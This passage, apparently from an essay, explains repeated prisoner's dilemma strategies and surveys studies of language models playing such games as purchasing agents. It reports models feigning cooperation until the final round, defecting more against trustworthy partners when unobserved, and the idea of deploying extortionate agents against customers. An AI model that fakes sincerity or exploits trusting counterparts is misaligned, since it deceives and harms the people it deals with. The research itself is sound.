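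The relevant p is also the share of first meetings that are with reciprocating firms, which can be much lower than their share of all firms. Suppose 90 of 100 firms reciprocate and keep one name for ten rounds, while the other ten always defect and take a new name every round. The purchasing agent then has 90 first meetings with honest firms and 100 with cheats, so p is 47%, not 90%. That is easily high enough to justify cooperating first if being cheated loses the agent 1, but far too low if it loses the agent 51.

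### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent both play tit-for-tat, and the carrier loses a pallet from a full order. The purchasing agent sees a short order and pays late. The supplier's agent responds by shipping short next time, but by then the purchasing agent has received a full order and gone back to paying on time. They keep taking turns punishing each other for the previous punishment, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

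A second mistake may end the feud or turn it into constant defection. In a very long game with occasional errors, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round, the same as if they chose every move by coin toss. Even if each player has only a 1% chance of slipping on each move, the chance of at least one slip in 100 rounds is 87%.

When Knight and colleagues added errors at that rate to Axelrod's second tournament, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Borufsen's program had a way to escape both alternating retaliation and mutual defection. It also reviewed its opponent every 25 rounds and stopped cooperating if the opponent seemed to be playing at random or defecting too much. The comparison is a little unfair to the other entrants, who might have included something similar if Axelrod had warned them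 about errors.

Generous tit-for-tat is a simpler remedy. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. If q is 1/3, a feud between two such players lasts for two retaliations on average. Forgiving too often invites cheating, however. An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R, which is 2. In the next round it loses R − S, which is 3, unless the first player forgives it. When the game is almost certain to continue, the opponent has no reason to cheat as long as

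3(1 − q) > 2,

so q must stay below 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the punishment is a little less certain to arrive, and the limit drops to about 26%.

An agent could instead play tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. According to Hilbe and colleagues, this strategy would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. But an opponent that defects in every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 per round, while the forgiving player averages 1.5. Random forgiveness is harder to exploit because the opponent can't tell which defections will go unpunished.

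Another strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates first. It then repeats its last move if that earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. Suppose one of two such players defects by mistake. It earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported that the strategy was unexpectedly successful in simulations of evolving populations.

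This strategy works much better with some payoffs than with others. An opponent that always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as a partner that always cooperates. Because the 5 comes first, defecting is the better choice for any δ below 1. The strategy can deter defection only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1 at these payoffs. If mutual cooperation earned each player 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be 1/3.

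Both forgiving strategies do worse than tit-for-tat against an opponent that never cooperates. The last two columns of this table leave out the first round.

| Strategy | After one slip between two players using it | Average against a permanent defector, S = 0 | Average against a permanent defector, S = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation until another slip | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 | −16 |
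| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 0.5 | −24.5 |

The limit on q protects against an opponent that weighs gains against losses. It doesn't take into account what forgiveness costs when the opponent will defect regardless, and with a stranger that is a live possibility. The purchasing agent should therefore forgive freely over a late delivery and hardly at all over a misuse of data. (The psychologist Charles Osgood recommended unilateral concessions to hostile states, which a later section covers.)

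In business the agent can also ask what went wrong. A supplier that sent a short order by accident can send the missing boxes, so nobody needs to retaliate, while one that meant to keep them will usually offer only an explanation.

### Cooperation when both sides know the end

If both sides know which round of a repeated prisoners' dilemma is the last, the argument that Nash described rules out cooperation in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Yet people who play such games in laboratories tend to cooperate for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player's type can make this cooperation rational.

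Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier's agent can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise it is selfish and calculating. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the supplier's agent ever does something that tit-for-tat wouldn't do, it reveals that it is selfish. The backwards argument then applies, and both sides defect for the rest of the game.
2. With n rounds left, the purchasing agent can cooperate until the other side defects, and defect from then on. Compared with mutual defection, this gains 2 a round if the supplier's agent plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 in total if it is selfish. The expected gain is at least 0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 1, which is positive once five rounds remain.
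3. The selfish supplier's agent therefore has something to lose. By defecting it gains a few points now and gives up many rounds of cooperation, so it imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near.

Their proof limits how early the imitation can stop. At the payoffs used here and a 10% chance, a selfish player is sure to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. This limit depends on that chance but not on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the imitation lasts for at least 938. It probably lasts longer, since the bound is loose. In one example from the paper, the bound allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although the players should defect only in the last one.

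The two agents can cooperate even when the purchasing agent knows that the supplier's agent is selfish. If the supplier's agent isn't sure that the purchasing agent knows this, it will still pretend not to be selfish, and the purchasing agent will go along with the pretence because both benefit. But not every doubt leads to cooperation. If the only doubt is whether the supplier's agent enjoys mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. If each side has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain.

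Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people and found it a good predictor of their play. Slight doubt about the number of rounds can also be enough to sustain cooperation, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that Axelrod got his results in games of fixed length because the limited set of entries removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects. In Nachbar's simulations, which kept that equilibrium, cheats eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

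According to the 1982 result, the selfish supplier behaves exactly like the sincere one until late in the game. An agent dealing with strangers can therefore expect good behaviour until then, but can't use it to tell the two types apart. After 900 honest rounds out of 1,000, the purchasing agent should still think there is only a 10% chance that its partner is sincere. It would be wise to keep the last few orders of a fixed contract small, or to leave open whether the contract will be renewed.

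### Extortion

Until 2012 most game theorists assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a whole family of them. In one of their examples, the extortioner looks only at the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

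| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. Write CC, CD and DC for the shares of rounds with each result, giving the extortioner's move first. It switches to defection 2/13 of the time after CC and half the time after CD. It switches back 7/26 of the time after DC, and never after mutual defection. Setting the two equal gives

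(2/13)CC + (1/2)CD = (7/26)DC, or 4CC + 13CD = 7DC.

A player's surplus is the amount by which their score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner's surplus is 2CC − CD + 4DC, and the victim's is 2CC + 4CD − DC. Subtracting three times the victim's surplus from the extortioner's leaves −4CC − 13CD + 7DC, which equals zero by the equation above. The extortioner's surplus is therefore three times the victim's, whatever the victim does.

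| The victim cooperates | Extortioner's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

A supplier's agent that played this way would honour most of its promised discounts, skipping enough to profit but not so many that the purchasing agent would do better by refusing to deal. The extortion would be visible only in the totals, not in any single broken promise, so the purchasing agent needs to keep a running account of what each side has gained.

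A player that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score against an extortioner, without considering why the extortioner behaves as it does, will probably end up cooperating fully. In Press and Dyson's numerical trials, it always did. If a firm trains its agent purely on the profit from each deal, an extortioner could in effect train that agent to accept a bad bargain.

The victim can also refuse to cooperate. Moving from full cooperation to none lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal makes sense if the extortioner may respond by asking for less. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and won't reconsider it, refusal only lowers the victim's payoff. Milinski notes in a review of extortion experiments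 that disciplining an extortioner this way may bring later benefits in repeated play, but cannot in a one-off ultimatum game.

A tit-for-tat player refuses to give in to extortion without having to detect it. In a long game, its average payoff always equals its opponent's, and this extortioner allows equal payoffs only at 1 each. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) calls strategies that resist extortion "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness, since an extortioner facing one must offer a better split to raise its own score. The victim can also look for another partner, an option covered in the section after next.

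People often refuse to cooperate with an extortioner even when refusing costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against an unseen opponent that was really a computer program. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but let the student come out ahead. The extortionate programs outscored the students they faced but earned only 19 to 21 cents a round, compared with about 24 cents for the generous ones. Students cooperated 34% of the time with extortioners and 68% of the time with generous programs, although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. A student who cooperated less with the stronger extortioner reduced its earnings by about 2.6 cents for every cent the student gave up.

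The students didn't know they were playing a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes an experiment in which people did know and played for longer. Extortion then earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Pride or a sense of fairness may protect people less against software, so a firm might profit from an extortionate agent as long as its customers thought of the agent as a mere program. The next section covers how language models play repeated games.

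Incentives from outside the game can also help extortion succeed. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), human players competed for a bonus that went to whoever finished ahead. Extortioners then held out when their partners tried to discipline them, and the partners gave in. A manufacturer creates the same kind of bonus if it rewards its purchasing agent for beating suppliers instead of for the value of the deals it makes. The 2018 review by Hilbe and colleagues also describes an experiment modelled on climate negotiations, in which people who weren't extortionate themselves voted for representatives who were. Principals may likewise be happy for an agent to do things they would be embarrassed to do themselves.

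### Where reciprocity stops working

Reciprocity works by threatening to withhold future gains, so it can't deter a theft worth more than those gains. Suppose one defection would bring the stranger 100 instead of 5. Tit-for-tat then fails however long the relationship lasts, because it punishes for only one round, and a cheat that then returns to cooperation loses only 3. Grim punishes permanently, but it works only if δ is at least 97/99, which means an expected relationship of about 50 rounds or more. Even then, retaliation can't recover stolen order data.

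Reciprocity also fails when the two sides will meet only once. An agent that opens with cooperation cannot respond to defection by withholding cooperation later, so it relies entirely on the stranger's honesty. Deposits and escrow work better in such cases.

Finally, the agent has to see what the other side did. Suppose the agent plays tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 but notices only a share m of defections. A supplier that cheats once gains 2 and expects to lose 0.9 × 3 × m in the next round, so the agent has to notice at least 74% of defections to deter cheating. Missing a defection has the same effect on the supplier's incentives as forgiving it. An agent that overlooks 20% of defections can forgive only about 7% of those it sees and still deter the supplier, and one that overlooks more than 26% can't deter the supplier even if it forgives nothing.

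The purchasing agent can count boxes and read invoices, so it can detect nearly all cheating on deliveries and prices. But it has almost no way to find out whether a supplier has passed the agent's order data to a competitor, so the threat of retaliation does very little to protect that data, however well the supplier has behaved on everything the agent can see.

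## How language models play repeated games with strangers

A firm that uses a language model for purchasing seldom tells it to play tit-for-tat or any other strategy, so the model's training and other instructions determine how it treats suppliers. To learn how models behave when no strategy is specified, researchers have had them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs, other models and copies of themselves.

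Akata and colleagues ran the best-known early study, which first circulated in 2023. If the other player defected once, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, defected for the rest of the game. It also coordinated poorly. In a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options, it failed to adopt the convention of taking turns. GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models differ in how they play.

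### When the game may end soon

A sensible player cooperates less when the other side is unlikely to be there next round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested whether language models do this by varying the chance that a match would end after each round and telling the models that chance. Each of the main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. All players played each other for the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

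The table gives the share of moves on which the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.25. Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation earns 4 on average and steady defection about 5.3, so Gemini was right to defect. Gemini grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending but cooperated anyway to build trust.

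The two models also reacted differently to being exploited. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16% of the time in the round after a partner exploited it, while Gemini did so only 3% of the time. These rates evidently depend a good deal on the opponents. In another tournament, where most opponents were language models, GPT-4o mini's rate was 47%, Gemini's was 9%, and Claude 3 Haiku's was 63%.

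Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in the harshest one before it disappeared. Luck could easily have moved the final populations by a copy or two, but it can't plausibly explain a gap between 2% and 96%.

### Strategies written down in advance

The manufacturer could instead have a model write out its policy before the agent meets anyone. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe strategies in words, 25 each for aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python programs, which played 1,000 rounds against one another.

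The cooperative and neutral strategies were hard to tell apart, and both mostly resembled tit-for-tat. The ones GPT-4o wrote cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time, while its aggressive strategies cooperated on 26% to 30% of moves.

Willis and colleagues then added errors, so that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Two players that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 a round. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 against each other. Claude's averaged 2.07, less than the 2.25 that two players would average by tossing coins, so an error in these games must often have led to long spells of mutual defection.

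Claude did better when it first planned for the problem as a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and then adapted its plan to the game. With this approach, its cooperative strategies averaged 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that the realistic setting made it easier for the model to allow for accidents. This is mildly encouraging for agents that deal with real accidents, such as lost pallets.

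Errors also helped aggressive players by making deliberate aggression harder to distinguish from mistakes. A supplier that sometimes ships short on purpose is similarly harder to spot if its carrier also loses boxes by accident. Successful strategies gradually replaced unsuccessful ones in simulated populations that began with equal numbers of each attitude. When Claude had criticised and revised its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over 16% of populations without errors and 37% of those with errors.

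Whatever its quality, a written strategy has one big advantage for the manufacturer, because someone can read it and test it against a thousand simulated cheats before using it on a real order.

### First and last moves across developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of models that decide move by move. It covers 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several group games. The models knew that the prisoner's dilemmas would last ten rounds. Average cooperation across the ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

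In the first round, a model has no record of the other player's behavior, so its opening move shows how it treats a stranger. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated at different points.

| Model | First round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 89% | 8.8% | 32% |
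| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 72% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 78% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 63% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 13% | 6.1% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Opus cooperates with every stranger in the first round. That is a good opening when being cheated does little harm, but a poor one when the first betrayal could do serious harm. None of the four prisoner's dilemmas tested a seriously harmful betrayal, since the payoff for cooperating with a defector was always zero. The 100% first-round cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of what Opus would do with a year of order data at stake.

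Most models retaliate immediately. Those in the table defected more than 90% of the time after the opponent defected, though GPT-5 Nano was hardly retaliating, since it defected against everyone. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after an opponent defected (22% of the time) than after an opponent cooperated (14%), which would give an opponent that noticed this a reason to defect more.

Low rates of forgiveness are a problem if defections can be accidents. Opus forgave 4.5% of defections. If two players forgave at that rate and always returned cooperation, one accidental defection, such as a lost pallet, would set off about 21 retaliations on average, compared with two if both forgave a third of the time. The real danger is probably smaller, because the 4.5% includes games against programs that never cooperate, which Opus was right not to forgive. Opus may be more willing to forgive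 a single accidental defection by a partner that usually cooperates.

In the last round, nobody can punish a defection. People in similar experiments usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, much as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts for a selfish player protecting its reputation. A supplier's agent that plays this way would look like a sincere partner until the final order.

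Affonso suggests that frontier Claude models cooperate to the end because training made cooperation a goal in itself, but concedes that they may simply not reason backwards from the last round. The reason matters to the agent's principal. An agent that cooperates on the last order is pleasant to deal with, but a supplier that knows this can safely cheat it on that order.

Cooperation rates also changed sharply between model generations. They fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. If a manufacturer upgrades its agent to a newer model, the agent may treat suppliers quite differently even if its instructions stay the same.

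Some of the other gaps between models are less reliable because the models faced different opponents. Nine of the more capable models played only fixed programs, once each, while the other 16 also played one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time and Opus 71.5%, but Haiku's opponents had defected in half of the preceding rounds and Opus's in only 28%. Opus may have caused some of its opponents' cooperation, since tit-for-tat cooperates more with a cooperative player. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves and how much from the opponents they faced.

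### Regular partners and changing partners

People cooperate much more with someone they will meet again. In a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small open models the same game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and disguised it by calling the two moves "blue" and "yellow".

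| Player | Same partner throughout | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time in both versions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. People cooperated much less with strangers, but none of the five models did, and two of them cooperated more.

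The people had good reason to be more careful with changing partners. Defecting gains a player 1 point in this game whatever the other player does, and the other player can't retaliate once the partners change. A purchasing agent that ignores this difference will trust a one-off seller as much as a supplier of ten years.

But the experiment doesn't quite isolate that difference. In the version with changing partners, the model also lost its record of the opponent's past moves and faced an opponent with no memory. Phi may have cooperated more because it no longer saw any defections to respond to. Each model seems to have played each version only once, so Gemma's five-point drop could easily be chance.

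Qwen cooperated in 100% of rounds, but its opponent was another copy of Qwen that also cooperated every time, so the result doesn't show how Qwen responds to defection. Qwen might always cooperate, or it might play tit-for-tat. Either strategy would earn 300 points here, compared with an average of 157 for the people with changing partners. Against an opponent that always defects, a pure cooperator would earn nothing in 100 rounds, while its opponent would earn 400 points.

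In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini also cooperated almost regardless of whether there would be another round. But Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted almost completely, so not all language models have this flaw. A firm would be unwise to rely on an instruction such as "you will probably never hear from this sender again" until it has tested its own agent. A spending limit for new senders, enforced by ordinary software, works whether or not the model acts on the instruction.

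### Strangers with a reputation and strangers without one

Most real strangers have some kind of record, even if it is only a marketplace score. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such a record. It used five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are ordinary instruction-tuned models. Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

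Each model played single rounds against strangers that had a public score between −5 and +5 and a short history consistent with that score. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the ordinary models 37 points more often. When the models had no information about the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the ordinary ones 20%.

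Cooperation also rose when the models were told that future opponents would see their choice, by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the others. When the choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect +5 than against one with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody will find out. The difference was small and may not mean much, but the incentive is real. A seller that leaves no record can gain by overcharging a manufacturer known for never disputing an invoice.

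A second experiment removed reputations. Five copies of a model each played ten rounds against every other copy, then met again in later episodes without knowing whom they were facing. An agent could see the moves in its current match and the total number of past cooperations and defections, but not who had made them. This resembles a market where everybody can easily change pseudonyms, except that each match is long enough for an agent to punish a cheat before it leaves.

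In some societies, two of the five members were told to keep cooperating and not retaliate. The other three then cooperated more than in a society without such members if they were reasoning models, but less if they were ordinary models. Perhaps the reasoning models treated the better totals as evidence that the next stranger would cooperate, while the ordinary models made little use of them.

People in games of known length tend to cooperate at first and defect near the end. The models were more erratic, defecting early and switching often between cooperation and defection. An agent that meets such a player can't assume that a defection in round two is part of a settled plan to cheat. Every society consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a Claude agent meets a Gemini agent and neither knows the other is a different model.

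### Recognising an opponent that exploits

An extortioner is harder to recognise than a permanent defector because it cooperates often enough to give its victim a reason to keep cooperating. Jung and colleagues tested whether models could recognise one, using the extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had set against students in 2014. The students had cooperated less with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. The models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program.

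Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. The gap was 33 points for the DeepSeek model and only 2 for Olmo. Llama and Gemma treated both kinds of program almost alike. Llama was very easy to exploit, because it cooperated 28 points more often after an opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

Qwen's weakness, by contrast, was that its written reasoning often compared the expected payoffs of a single round, where defection always scores higher, so it defected on generous partners too. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to remind it that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Its gap rose from 53 to 80 points, mostly because it now kept cooperating with generous opponents. The same reminder did not help an ordinary model. A firm might well put such a sentence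 in its purchasing agent's instructions for regular suppliers, but it would be bad advice for a one-off sale.

It is less clear how quickly models notice a change in strategy. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), the opponent switched strategy in the middle of a game. The best-performing model took 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4. But the study had only ten human participants, and the paper contradicts itself on whether models adapt faster or more slowly than people. The result is weak evidence that models are not extremely slow to adapt.

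Payne and Alloui-Cros used other models to classify a sample of the explanations that models gave for their moves. The models discussed their opponent slightly less often after it defected than after it cooperated. For Gemini, the figures were 70% and 79% of explanations. OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they discussed an opponent that had just defected, and never when they didn't, though there were only about 23 such cases. It would take little effort to have a purchasing agent write down what a broken promise suggests about the sender before it replies, but this might change only its explanations and not its behaviour.

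### Whether the models play or recite

All these models were trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, and some name tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, in their explanations. A model may therefore cooperate because it has recognised a famous puzzle. Disguising the game doesn't help much, since the models still seemed to recognise it and wrote textbook strategies when Willis and colleagues presented it as a story without technical terms.

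The results may also depend on details nobody thought important. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten-round games, 30 times under each condition. They described the player as a strategic agent that wants to maximise its payoff, and changed only the layout of that description. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with a bulleted list than with a plain paragraph.

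Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more when its description was a table than when it was a paragraph. Always defecting against this opponent earns 2 points a round more than always cooperating, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in essentially every round with the paragraph.

The effect of layout varied enormously between models:

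| Model | Largest shift in cooperation from changing the layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

Describing the same payoffs in moral terms made the models more cooperative. Changing how they saw past moves made little difference, usually less than 10 points. Story details can also matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academics hiding findings from a colleague, but stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering.

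Payne and Alloui-Cros offer the best defence of the experiments. Their models couldn't simply have recalled the right answer, because the matches ended at random and some of the opponents were other language models, about which there was little to memorise. Models presumably trained on much the same literature also played differently from one another. Gemini apparently acted on its own calculations, even when they were wrong. It nearly always defected in the harshest tournament, but cooperated once when it miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33.

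One slip is weak evidence, though Gemini's fall from 85% cooperation to 2% as the matches got shorter supports the same conclusion. But this doesn't answer the audit's objection, because a model can choose its moves by reasoning and still reason differently when the same facts are presented as a list. Ye and colleagues accept that experiments on people are also sensitive to wording, but reply that other sciences have routine checks for this, which research on simulated societies mostly lacks. Affonso's comparison partly guards against the problem by randomising the names and order of the moves, but it didn't test different personas or cover stories at scale.

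Ye and colleagues are mainly concerned with researchers who use models as stand-ins for people, but for the manufacturer, the sensitivity itself is the important result. An employee who reformats the purchasing agent's role description into bullet points might change how the agent treats every supplier. The moral framing also raises the possibility that a stranger could soften an agent by writing about trust and partnership. In the audit this language came from the instructions, so it is not yet clear whether it works as well coming from an opponent.

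### From the matrix to the inbox

In all of these games, the player knows exactly what the opponent did. But a purchasing agent might get an email saying that the carrier lost two pallets, and it has to decide whether that was a defection. Even a model that retaliates 95% of the time in a game won't retaliate against a padded invoice unless it notices the padding.

A cheat using ordinary language can also apologise, blame somebody else or promise to do better, none of which is possible in a matrix game. In the simulated New York described earlier, agents that resisted a first bad suggestion often gave in later. The purchasing agent, for its part, can ask for proof or telephone the supplier, so it can try to find out what happened before deciding whether to forgive or retaliate. The games therefore probably make models look better at punishing cheats than they would be in practice, and perhaps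 worse at recovering from honest mistakes.

The models are ageing too.

| Study | Main models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 2024–2025 |
| Willis and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 |
| Affonso | GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.0 to 3.1, Claude 4.5 and 4.6 | 2024–2026 |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 |
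| Jung and colleagues | Small Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo models | 2024–2025 |
| Gao and Raffo | Small Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models | Mostly 2023–2024 |

The study that compared partners and strangers most directly used some of the oldest and weakest models. Newer models may well handle the distinction better, but extrapolating would be rash because cooperation rose over several generations of Google's models while it fell in OpenAI's.

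The cooperation rates themselves are therefore of little use to a manufacturer choosing an agent. But the differences are large enough that choosing a model amounts to choosing a policy towards strangers, and the firm should find out which policy it has chosen. It can run its own agent, with its real instructions, against a few scripted suppliers: an honest one, one that makes a single mistake, one that cheats on the last order, and one that takes the advance and ships nothing. It should reword the scripts and the instructions between runs, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, so the agent still needs limits on what it can lose.

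## Refusing to continue

A purchasing agent that punishes a cheating supplier by paying late still depends on that supplier for boxes. It could instead stop ordering and look for another supplier. Exit protects the manufacturer from further cheating and can't start a feud. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that being able to change opponents also lets a player return to cooperating after it has defected on a grim opponent. If it had to stay, its only sensible choice would be to defect until the game ends. The paper also cites Vanberg and Congleton, who argued in 1992 that exit is the moral choice. Their "Opt-for-Tat" strategy, which answers defection by leaving, did better than tit-for-tat in tournaments like Axelrod's.

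But a player that cheats can also leave. At the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that defects on a new trusting partner each round gets 5 every time. With δ = 0.9, its total discounted payoff is 50, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Retaliation doesn't deter such a player, because it leaves before anyone can retaliate. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call these players "serial defectors" and suspect that AI agents, such as trading bots, can hide their identities more easily than people can.

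Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2006), in *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game in which either player can end the partnership after any round. Each then gets a random new partner who knows nothing about their past. Full trust in strangers can't last in this game, because a player could cheat a trusting partner, leave, and do the same to the next one. It can't last where agents can easily change their names for the same reason.

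The victim can't fix this with a harsher punishment because, as Berker and Conitzer observe, a partner facing anything worse than the end of the relationship would end it. The most a victim can do is make the cheater start again with somebody else, so cooperation depends on how unpleasant starting again is.

### Making a fresh start costly

Suppose every player defects for the first k rounds with any new partner and cooperates from then on. If a partner departs from this plan, the player leaves and starts again with someone else. Berker and Conitzer call the opening rounds "hazing". Between the manufacturer and a supplier, these rounds might be orders at list price, with no favours on either side. Hazing works like the dues imposed on newcomers under cheap pseudonyms, except that here both sides bear the loss.

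With k = 1 and δ = 0.9, a new partnership is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Once the partners are cooperating, a player that keeps cooperating can expect 30. If it defects and restarts, it gets 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, so defecting yields slightly more and cooperation fails. With k = 2, a new partnership is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 26.2. Defecting then yields 5 + 0.9 × 26.2 = 28.6, which is less than 30, so cooperation holds.

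| Opening rounds of defection (k) | Value of a new partnership | Defect once cooperating, then restart | Keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 1 | 28 | 30.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 30 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 30 |

A cheat gains T − R now and loses R − P in each opening round it has to repeat, so cooperation needs

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ T − R.

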